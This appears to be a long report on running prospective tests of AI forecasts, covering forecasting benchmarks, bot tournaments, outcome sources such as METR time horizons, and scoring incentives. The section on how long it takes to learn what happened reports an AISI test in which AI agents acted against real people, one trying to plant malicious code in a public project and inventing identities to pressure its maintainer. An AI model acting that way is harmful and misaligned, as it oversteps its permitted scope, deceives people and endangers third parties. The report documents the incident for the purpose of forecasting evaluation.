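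A sympathetic grader can be too generous. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, described what he expected AI to look like over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author also worked on the scenario, said "He got it all right", then listed several misses. US limits on chip exports and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy both came earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen. His record is still impressive for 2021, but nobody can say what fraction of his claims came true, because no list of them was fixed at the time.

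The annual State of AI Report has published and graded its own predictions since 2018. It gave partial credit to a prediction of both a backlash against data centres and an effect on the 2026 elections, because only the backlash was established. A grader who counts such cases as half right will report a higher hit rate than one who counts only full hits. Neither rate measures skill without a reference forecast to compare it with.

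### Whether people underestimated AI

The AI Digest survey does not support the claim that forecasts for 2025 were generally too low. Its median was clearly too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, clearly too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern, and close on the other two. On FrontierMath, its respondents forecast 40% for the end of 2025. At least seven months after they did so, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026. His forecast was too low, but that does not show that almost everyone's was.

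The evidence for 2026 is stronger, and much of it comes from forecasts recorded beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that by May, AI had nearly reached the LEAP experts' median forecast for December on METR's measure of software tasks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by December, but Todd reports $100 billion by July. In January, Cotra forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. After a new model reached about 12 hours in February, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative", and guessed that the year-end figure would exceed 100 hours. The February measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she had also seen the model solve 14 of 19 tasks that take people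 more than eight hours.

The *AI 2027* team was surprised too. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that AI coding had advanced faster than the team expected, after a year in which their expected dates had moved later. In August they published a model of how fast AI would accelerate its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that METR's estimates for Anthropic implied progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even the team's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. On that measure, progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which they had graded as behind schedule. This is better evidence than a revised grade because the forecast was public before METR's report, although METR's figure is an estimate with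 a wide range.

These results share a cause, the rapid improvement of a few companies' models, so they count as far fewer independent cases. Other measures moved less. Cotra forecast that an index combining 37 benchmarks would rise from 154 in January to 169 by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project put it at 161 in August, slightly below a straight line between those two values. It also found no increase in its poll measure of public concern.

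People who followed AI closely seem to have been roughly right about benchmarks in 2025 and too cautious about software, mathematics and revenue in 2026. The second AI Digest survey will be a better check than another scorecard, because its organisers chose the questions before most of the year's surprises and can count forecasts that were too high as well as too low after 31 December. The survey closed on 25 January 2026 and covers benchmarks, revenue, AI's effect on productivity and public opinion at the end of the year.

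## What live tests of AI forecasters show about running a testing system

Two organisations run continuous prospective tests in which AI systems answer questions about future events. New questions appear at least every two weeks, whereas panels and surveys collect people's forecasts about once a month at most. The systems submit their forecasts automatically, and software calculates the scores. Most of the questions are not about AI, but the tests work much like CSEP's daily experiment in California, and their organisers have already met problems that a testing centre for AI forecasts would face.

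### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, whose software collects new questions every night from nine sources (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Four are prediction markets and forecasting websites, where a price or an average of users' forecasts already gives each event a probability. The other five are public data series on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. The software turns these into questions by filling in templates, for example to ask whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date.

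Every two weeks the software draws a set of questions, ten days before the forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people on some of the same questions. Sets had 1,000 questions at first and 500 by August 2026. AI teams receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline, too late to answer them all by hand. They give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each data question, for dates between a week and ten years ahead. Outside teams send ForecastBench only their forecasts, so the institute cannot check what produced them, whereas CSEP's centres ran the modellers' code themselves.

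Scoring also runs every night. The software scores data questions against the latest published figures, so a later revision can change an old score. In the original design, it scored a market question against the previous day's market price until the question resolved. This gives earlier results but rewards entrants for agreeing with the market in the meantime.

Entrants who join in different months answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes the remedy, which is to subtract an estimate of each question's difficulty. For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 70% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a Brier score of 0.04, or −0.05 after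 the adjustment, and one who said 70% gets exactly zero. Data questions have no price, so the institute fits a statistical model to all the scores:

Brier score = forecaster effect + question effect + error

The question effect is an estimate of a question's difficulty, and a question counts as hard if forecasters who did well elsewhere did badly on it. These estimates can link two rounds only through entrants that took part in both. The superforecasters answered only one round, in July 2024, so comparing them with a system from 2026 depends on a chain of other entrants linking the rounds in between.

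In that round, 39 superforecasters answered 200 questions, and their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096. The median forecast from 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

### Metaculus's tournaments

According to *FutureEval*, Metaculus holds a $50,000 tournament for forecasting programs, or bots, every four months and a $1,000 one every two weeks. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. A new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on Metaculus, answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each, while the bots could forecast only in the last 90 minutes. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots could not copy them.

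Luck accounts for part of the top score among 173 bots, so Metaculus used separate questions to choose which bots to compare with the professionals. It ranked the bots on the questions that the professionals had not answered, took the top ten and combined their forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It then compared this team's forecasts with the professionals' combined forecasts on the 99 questions that both groups had answered. Under this rule, a bot called cassi missed the team even though it ranked sixth over all 297 questions.

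When a yes-or-no question resolves yes, the team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
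| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the spring result, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which appeared on 1 December, reports the summer result. The summer interval is derived from the reported p-value of 0.935. The professionals were still ahead in both seasons, but both leads were well within what chance could explain. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

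If scores varied as much as they did in the spring tournament, a gap of 1.25 points would need about 800 shared questions to reach statistical significance, or eight tournaments of that size. The bot team had gained almost 19 points in the year before, so the gap would have changed long before anyone could measure it. Unlike earthquake models, which stay the same while testers wait for more earthquakes, AI forecasters keep changing, so a testing centre would need many questions per month to rank them at all.

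Metaculus also enters about 65 bots of its own. They share one prompt and stay the same all season, while outside developers may change their bots. Some of the Metaculus bots form pairs that differ only in how much reasoning the model does before answering. The version with more reasoning scored higher in all eight pairs, which would happen by luck about once in 256 times if the questions were independent. Such pairs show what caused a difference, as the two ETAS models with different smoothing do, whereas a leaderboard of rival systems can't show the cause.

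### The dispute over parity

In July 2026, after Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the institute compared AI systems with superforecasters in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It found that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had also overtaken the superforecasters' median on market questions. Tests of whether the systems and superforecasters were equally accurate gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

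A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good, or only that they have answered too few questions to reveal a difference. The institute acknowledged that many intervals overlapped substantially and that the results fitted parity better than AI superiority. It also warned that its comparison with the 2024 answers becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied in *Not So Fast* that AI teams had spent two years improving their systems while the human answers stayed fixed. In April, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had also objected that the AI systems faced different questions, from sources that developers by then knew. These objections are fair, but the complaint that the superforecasters had not worked in teams is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let them see and discuss each other's forecasts for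 roughly the second half of the nine days. Still, each question received about eight forecasts on average, compared with 16 or more in a basic Good Judgment project, so a larger human group might have done better.

Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's professionals, who had been winning "by a large margin". That was true of the published tournaments, the latest of which had ended a year earlier. The spring result, published in September, showed that the margin had almost disappeared.

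ForecastBench gave market prices to the superforecasters and to many of the AI systems. In *The Copier Line*, a forum post from August, Dominus (2026) checked whether anyone had improved on those prices. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after correcting for the 527 tests.

That test was harsher than Dominus's summary implies. It compared forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, but entrants had been given a price from ten days earlier, which was less accurate (a Brier score of 0.084 versus 0.077). Given enough questions, someone who copied the supplied price would therefore count as worse than the market. Dominus separately estimated how a copier would score, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better. Most entries therefore did poorly, but the analysis doesn't show that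 every entrant failed to beat the price they were given.

The two entries closest to beating the market were Cassi's (p = 0.004 before the correction) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that neither needs the correction, because other people had named both before the analysis. That is true of the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its comparison group before any outcomes were known, but not of Cassi, which the institute named because it was leading on largely the same questions. However, the superforecasters' result is based on only 57 resolved market questions.

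The published scores caused further confusion. In March, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, replaced the Brier score on the leaderboard with an index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

The Forecasting Research Institute described its index as strictly proper, but conceded the error after a reader objected. The error does not affect the rankings. The superforecasters' index on market questions then fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The institute adds the average difficulty of all market questions back in before taking the square root, and Dominus calculates that this average had risen by 37%. The change applied to every entrant, so it cannot explain why Cassi took the lead. But anyone comparing the two scores would think the superforecasters had become less accurate.

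The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. Good Judgment predicts that another single round will only produce a superforecaster baseline that becomes outdated again. Metaculus avoids this by having professionals answer new questions alongside the bots in each comparison, and a testing centre should budget to do the same.

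### Leakage, luck and copying

Testing AI systems on past questions would be much quicker, but Paleka and colleagues warn that later information can leak into such tests in many ways. Karger and colleagues point out that a model's knowledge cutoff is usually an estimate, and later stages of training can add newer facts. A search tool restricted to old pages may return one that somebody has since edited. The choice of questions can also give away answers. If a set of resolved questions includes one about whether an event will happen by 2040, the event must already have happened.

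FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, found in its own tests that a model trained closer to the test dates may search more effectively because it knows the recent news better, even if it knows none of the outcomes. Rankings should therefore come from live questions, though past questions are still useful for developing a forecaster.

Entering many bots gives a team an advantage even when the questions are live. The averages of Metaculus's top ten bots in spring had 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of roughly 2.2. If one team entered ten equally good bots with independent errors, its best would score about 3.3 points above its true level by luck. The ten scores would typically span 6.6 points, compared with 5.7 for the actual top ten. Such leads have disappeared on ForecastBench. Good Judgment reports that four Google DeepMind entries ranked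 above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's provisional leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April. A testing centre could make each team name one main entry in advance, or use a separate set of questions to choose finalists, as Metaculus does.

Models can copy a market price they are given. The Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Starting from the price is sensible for someone who needs a good probability, so the test should use the price as the reference forecast and report how much each entrant improves on it. By Dominus's figures, ForecastBench's own models had a median index of 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so most of the models'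 apparent skill came from the price, and their changes tended to make it worse.

Bot developers also found a fault in Metaculus's scoring. Some numerical questions could only have whole-number answers, but the software treated every value in the range as possible. A bot could raise its score by putting narrow spikes of probability on the whole numbers, without knowing any more about the outcome. Metaculus had to convert these questions to another format when it discovered the problem. A testing centre that accepts automated entrants should expect people to look for such faults from the first day.

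### AI forecasters on questions about AI

AI forecasters could answer every question in a test of AI forecasts at little cost, and comparing their forecasts with those of human experts would show whether the experts add anything to what a program can find out. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already displays forecasts by three companies' systems beside those of experts and the Metaculus community. But good results on general questions may not carry over to questions about AI. AI was only one of 17 categories in Metaculus's spring questions, which ranged from elections to sport.

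The limited evidence on AI questions is discouraging. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it did solve one. This is one event, and Alexander notes that some experts see no special problem with forecasting AI. Still, the AI forecasters made the same mistake as the humans, so adding them to a panel would not have corrected it.

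Many questions about AI risk are also conditional, such as how likely a serious accident is if a certain law passes. According to Alexander, about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. The institute is preparing a new test.

A conflict of interest arises when a company's model forecasts that company's progress. One of Metaculus's spring questions was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. The ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey after the tournament all used OpenAI models in their final forecasts, so OpenAI's models were helping to forecast a decision by OpenAI. Nine of the ten used GPT-5.4, so their ten bots may also provide much less than ten independent opinions.

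A developer could give its model the kind of inside knowledge an employee might have, such as internal plans. It could also train the model, deliberately or not, to overestimate its products or underestimate accidents. Proper scoring would expose such a bias over many short-term questions. But if the question concerned a rare accident or a milestone due in 2035, the company could benefit from a favourable forecast for years before scoring exposed the bias. xAI and Google DeepMind already enter systems in ForecastBench, so if it added more questions about AI companies, there would be a conflict of interest from the start.

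Testers could look for this bias by giving models from several companies the same prompt and the same news. Suppose company A's model gives A's products a 60% chance of reaching various targets, while the other models average 45%. If the models' forecasts match for every other company's products, the 15-point gap is specific to A. Only the outcomes can show whether the gap comes from bias or better information. Testers should therefore score each model's forecasts about its own developer separately and leave them out of any combined forecast.

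AI forecasters would be most useful for producing reference forecasts, with one version kept fixed and another updated as new models appear. The fixed version should run on a model whose weights the centre can store, because a company can change or withdraw a model it offers only online.

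## Deciding what happened: outcome records and resolution criteria for AI

CSEP scores forecasts against earthquake catalogues that monitoring networks already published for other purposes. The networks have no stake in which forecast scores best. Their catalogues cover a whole region, reach the testing centre within a day and usually change little afterwards. An outcome record for AI also needs to be independent of forecasters and AI companies, have good coverage, appear quickly and stay stable. No existing source meets all these requirements, so testers have to choose a source for each question and write resolution criteria that allow for its faults.

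### Benchmark results

Benchmark scores are the easiest AI outcomes to look up. The AI Digest survey used them for five of its questions about 2025, but three of those outcomes were less certain than the published numbers make them look.

The recorded outcome for RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, was 1.13. According to Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved this score on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 might have done better, but they had not been evaluated. Untested models can only make the recorded highest score too low, while missing tasks can distort it in either direction. The highest achievable score is about 1.82 averaged over all seven tasks, and between 1.54 and 2.03 over five, depending on which two are missing. The median forecast of 1.1 was very close to the recorded outcome, but a fuller test could easily have changed that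 outcome.

Epoch AI first reported an outcome of 66.3% for OSWorld, which tests AI on simple computer tasks, and changed it to 72.6% after writing its analysis. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The benchmark also changed during the year. An update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, and the maintainers later changed another 10% of the instructions. About 10% of the tasks also use live data from the web. The starting score of 24.5% and the final score therefore came from substantially different tests.

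The starting and final FrontierMath scores came from different evaluators. OpenAI reported the starting value of 24% for o3, and Epoch AI measured the final value of 40.7%. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7%, so the score rose by 22 points during 2025 on its measurements alone, compared with about 17 points from OpenAI's starting value.

Testers can prevent most of these problems by naming the evaluator, the benchmark version and the date they will read the score, and by storing a copy of the tasks. The same evaluator should also rerun the starting model alongside the new ones. Models that the evaluator has not tested are harder to deal with. A question can ask for the highest score "among models that the evaluator has tested", but the answer then depends partly on which models the evaluator had time to test. The testing centre would do better to pay for the missing runs.

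### When the source disappears

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, and the organisers voided the question. They had little choice, because only OpenAI assigned the ratings and the question included no other way to resolve it.

Voiding a question is harmless only if the reason is unrelated to the answer. Suppose that 100 questions each have a 40% chance of resolving yes, and that companies drop half of the categories in which the rating was about to rise, voiding those questions. On average, 20 of the remaining 80 questions, or 25%, resolve yes, and a forecaster who correctly said 40% looks badly calibrated. There is no evidence that OpenAI dropped persuasion for this reason, but testers should report how many questions they void and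 avoid depending on a category that a company can abolish. They could copy the company's definition into the question and name an outside evaluator to apply it.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon has become one of the most widely forecast measures of AI progress. METR records how long human experts take to complete a set of software tasks, then fits a curve that relates this time to a model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR is independent of the companies whose models it tests, and it publishes its analysis code.

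METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is incomplete by design and warns readers not to treat it as a full record of the most capable models. Before the November 2026 update, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measurement. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, partly because people have to check whether the model cheated on a task, and publication can come much later. A model released in mid-December may therefore have no result by the end of the year.

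Stability is a bigger problem. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how the organisation enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January 2026 and measured 14 models again. Some 50% horizons moved a long way:

| Model | Old task set (minutes) | New task set (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
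| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

A question about whether GPT-5's horizon exceeded three hours would have resolved no in December 2025 and yes in February 2026, although the model was the same. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but a threshold question resolves on the central estimate. In March, METR corrected a separate mistake in its calculations.

The growth rate seems more stable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every 131 days, that would shift the date when models pass a threshold by more than five months. But this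 analysis kept the tasks fixed. When METR changed them, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, about 21%.

Equal percentage increases in an AI's time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends a straight line through the first increase is partly extrapolating a property of the tasks rather than AI progress.

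The record is weakest for the most capable models. Of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, only 5 had measured human completion times. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting for noisy task lengths might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. From May, METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on its page. That task set therefore could not have reliably settled Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026, which concerned 24-hour tasks.

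In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and note that such capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one new task requires models to design evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs judged none of them useful. Such tasks are closer to real research than automatically graded coding tasks, but the outcome depends on the judges and their standards, which can change over several years.

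Testers using time horizons should specify the task set, the version of the analysis, and whether the first published estimate counts or the latest one on a stated date. Asking for the ratio of a new model's time horizon to an old one's on the same tasks would reduce the effect of a revision but not eliminate it, because a revision can raise one model's estimate and lower another's, as the table shows. Testers also need a fallback source that is independent of METR. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so it would repeat any error or gap.

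### Incident databases and reports required by law

No network of instruments records serious AI accidents the way seismometers record earthquakes. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports that people submit and editors review, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news stories automatically. Both are independent of the AI companies, but their counts depend on what journalists notice. If the press covers 10% of incidents in one year and 15% in the next, the count rises by half even if the number of incidents stays the same. Editors can also add old incidents later, so testers would have to store a copy on an agreed date, as CSEP does with its earthquake catalogues.

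Legal duties to report could improve coverage because they don't depend on press interest. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, but the office must publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year from January 2027. This information might settle a question about how many incidents companies reported, but probably not one about a particular company or event.

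The EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. The Act does not require the AI Office to publish the reports. Unpublished reports are of little use for a public test of forecasts unless the office agrees to use them to answer specific questions.

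### What companies know and the public doesn't

Some of the most important outcomes happen inside companies. Anthropic publishes risk reports that discuss how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. These reports contain information nobody else has, but Anthropic is reporting on itself. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and wording. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites.

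The next report, in August, shows how a threshold can hide how close a result was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A forecasting question with a threshold of 2 would have resolved no on the public text, which did not show how close the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early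 warning threshold.

Giving an outside evaluator access helps only partly. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff saw internal results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

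The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. The report also lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

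The outcome would have been disputable even with all the evidence, because METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how its staff analyse the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. If the question had been only whether Anthropic's progress had doubled, the adjudicator could have reached either answer by choosing a different analysis.

For outcomes like this, a testing centre could give an evaluator the exact question and formula before the evaluator sees any data. The evaluator would publish only the answer and store the evidence under seal, and a second evaluator with the same access would repeat the calculation. METR's freedom to publish its main conclusions suggests that a company might accept such terms if it has strong enough reasons to disclose. The company would still decide what the evaluators saw, and outsiders would still have to trust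 them.

### How long it takes to learn what happened

Usable facts about a test incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models, emerged quickly, but an explanation took longer. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which AI agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some agents acted against real people and organisations. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the investigation found no real-world harm.

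AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, had reported the details by 6 August, nine days later. AISI did not publish its analysis of why the main model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attacked a real project until 23 October, 87 days after the discovery. A question about whether an agent had attacked a real project could have resolved in August, but a question about the cause could not have resolved until at least late October. In its first report, AISI still could not tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real, and was planning an outside review by METR. A question that closes on 31 December therefore needs several more months before anyone resolves it.

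The case also shows that incidents are hard to count. AISI catalogued 19 actions in 10 runs, most of them part of one sustained effort by one agent, and called the whole affair an incident. A forecast of five incidents in 2026 could be far too low or far too high, depending on whether the unit is an action, a run or the whole affair. The count for earlier years may also change, because AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

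### A complete question about cyberattacks

The question "Will AI cause a serious cyber incident in 2027?" has no definite answer, because reasonable people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about what "cause", "serious" and "incident" mean. It also leaves open whether an attack that begins in 2027 counts if nobody discovers it until 2028. A version that testers could score might read: "Will a cyberattack that meets the conditions below begin between 1 January and 31 December 2027, Greenwich time?"

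| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Threshold | At least $100 million in direct losses, or at least 24 hours without hospital, electricity, water or payment services for 100,000 people or more |
| Attribution | An AI agent gained access to a system and carried out at least one later step of the attack, without a person approving each step. It does not matter whether anyone intended the harm |
| Source | A public report by the US, UK or EU cybersecurity agency (CISA, NCSC or ENISA) that states both of these facts as at least likely |
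| Deadline | The report must appear by 31 December 2028. Later revisions do not change the result |
| Fallback | If no agency has reported on the attack, reports by two security firms from a list fixed in advance, each based on its own investigation |
| Adjudicator | Three named people with no ties to the forecasters or AI companies, who decide by majority without seeing the forecasts and publish their reasons by 31 January 2029 |

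If no source reports a qualifying attack by the deadline, the question resolves no. The sources must investigate separately, so that two firms repeating the same rumour do not count as confirmation. An attack would not qualify if a gang used a chatbot to write its malware but ran the attack itself. If a criminal released an agent that found its own way into a hospital network, the attack would count if the damage was large enough. The AISI incident would not have counted, because it caused no known losses. Before locking the question, testers should give the adjudicators a dozen invented cases and rewrite any rule the adjudicators disagree on.

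That last answer is correct under the rules, but many people would say that an agent deceiving a stranger to plant malicious code is the kind of event they wanted to forecast. The precise version also leaves out espionage that interrupts nothing. Ten thousand AI-run thefts of $50,000 each would cost $500 million, but none would reach the threshold. An attack in which a person clicked "approve" at every step without reading would fail the attribution rule, no matter how little the person contributed.

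Secrecy creates another gap between what a question measures and the danger itself. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a qualifying attack, and a 50% chance that the sources would identify AI's role by the deadline if one occurred. Ignoring false reports, a forecaster should answer 10%. If better investigation raises the chance of identification to 80%, the right forecast rises to 16%, though attacks are no more likely. A no would also be fairly weak reassurance, because with a 50% chance of identification, the forecaster should still think there was an 11% chance that an attack had happened without being recognised.

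### Narrow questions and broad ones

Because AGI is hard to define, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it exists. The question avoids a long technical definition, and no AI company controls the answer. But Bostrom could die, decline to comment or change his idea of AGI, and someone would have to decide whether a qualified remark in an interview counted as an affirmation. The Forecasting Research Institute reported forecasts of 1% from superforecasters and 9% from experts, a gap that might reflect disagreement about AI or about how Bostrom would judge it.

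A panel would keep the advantage of human judgement without depending on one person. Testers could appoint nine people and their substitutes in advance, give each panellist the same evidence on a fixed date and ask whether AI had caused a serious cyber incident in 2027, in the ordinary sense of the words. They would then publish the vote. Panellists could consider the espionage, small thefts and careless approvals that the precise question does not cover. Forecasters would have to predict the panel's standards as well as the events, but they could study its answers to practice cases first.

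Panels will sometimes be wrong, and their errors, like other errors in the outcome record, matter most for rare events. If a panel is wrong 10% of the time whether or not the event happened, an event with a true probability of 30% will appear to happen 34% of the time, which is tolerable, but one with a true probability of 1% will appear to happen about 11% of the time. Testers can therefore reasonably use broad questions judged by a panel for developments that have a substantial chance of happening, such as AI taking over most of the work in some profession. For rare disasters, they need narrow rules and documentary evidence, even though some of the harm they care about will go uncounted.

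## Incentives for forecasters, AI companies and scorers

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. But many forecasters care more about something else, such as winning first prize, protecting a reputation or influencing a policy. AI companies and the people who run the tests also have their own interests.

### Exaggerating to win

Suppose Anna and Ben compete for a single prize on one question, whether a model will pass a certain test by June. Anna believes the chance is 80% and expects Ben to say 90%. If she reports 80%, she beats him only if the model fails, so by her own estimate she has a 20% chance of the prize. If she reports 95%, she beats him whenever the model passes, and her chance rises to 80%. Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score by 0.15², or 0.0225, but the prize depends only on who scores better. *Incentive-Compatible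 Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses the same two beliefs to show how a single prize distorts proper scoring.

An honest forecaster may have no chance of winning a contest. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 50% and three contestants forecast 50%, 90% and 10%. The first contestant is exactly right but always loses to one of the others. She would win half the time if she switched to 0% or 100%.

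Adding questions helps less than one might expect. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, considers 100 questions that each have a true probability of 50%. A contestant who randomly answers 40% or 60% on each question has roughly a 15% chance of beating one who always answers 50%. With twenty such rivals, at least one will beat the contestant who always answers 50% about 95% of the time. Aldous also simulated 300 contestants of varying accuracy answering 100 questions with a range of probabilities. In the simulation with the most accurate field, the most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate contestant. Aldous notes that his model assumes independent errors, whereas real forecasters read the same evidence and tend to err together.

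A strong favourite is instead tempted to protect a lead by moving towards rivals' forecasts. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that this temptation can persist however many questions there are. Suppose one forecaster knows that every event has a probability of either 90% or 10%, while her rivals always say 50%. With 32 questions, reporting 70% and 30% raises her chance of winning, but only from about 99.92% to over 99.99%. Even a slight preference for an accurate record would therefore be enough for her to report the true probabilities.

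Contestants do use these tactics. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest on US college basketball, run by the data-science website Kaggle. He modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes leading his mathematics department's football tournament with a few games left and switching to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. A blind test prevents such late changes by locking all forecasts before the first outcome, but contestants can still exaggerate their forecasts from the start.

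### Choosing the winner by lottery

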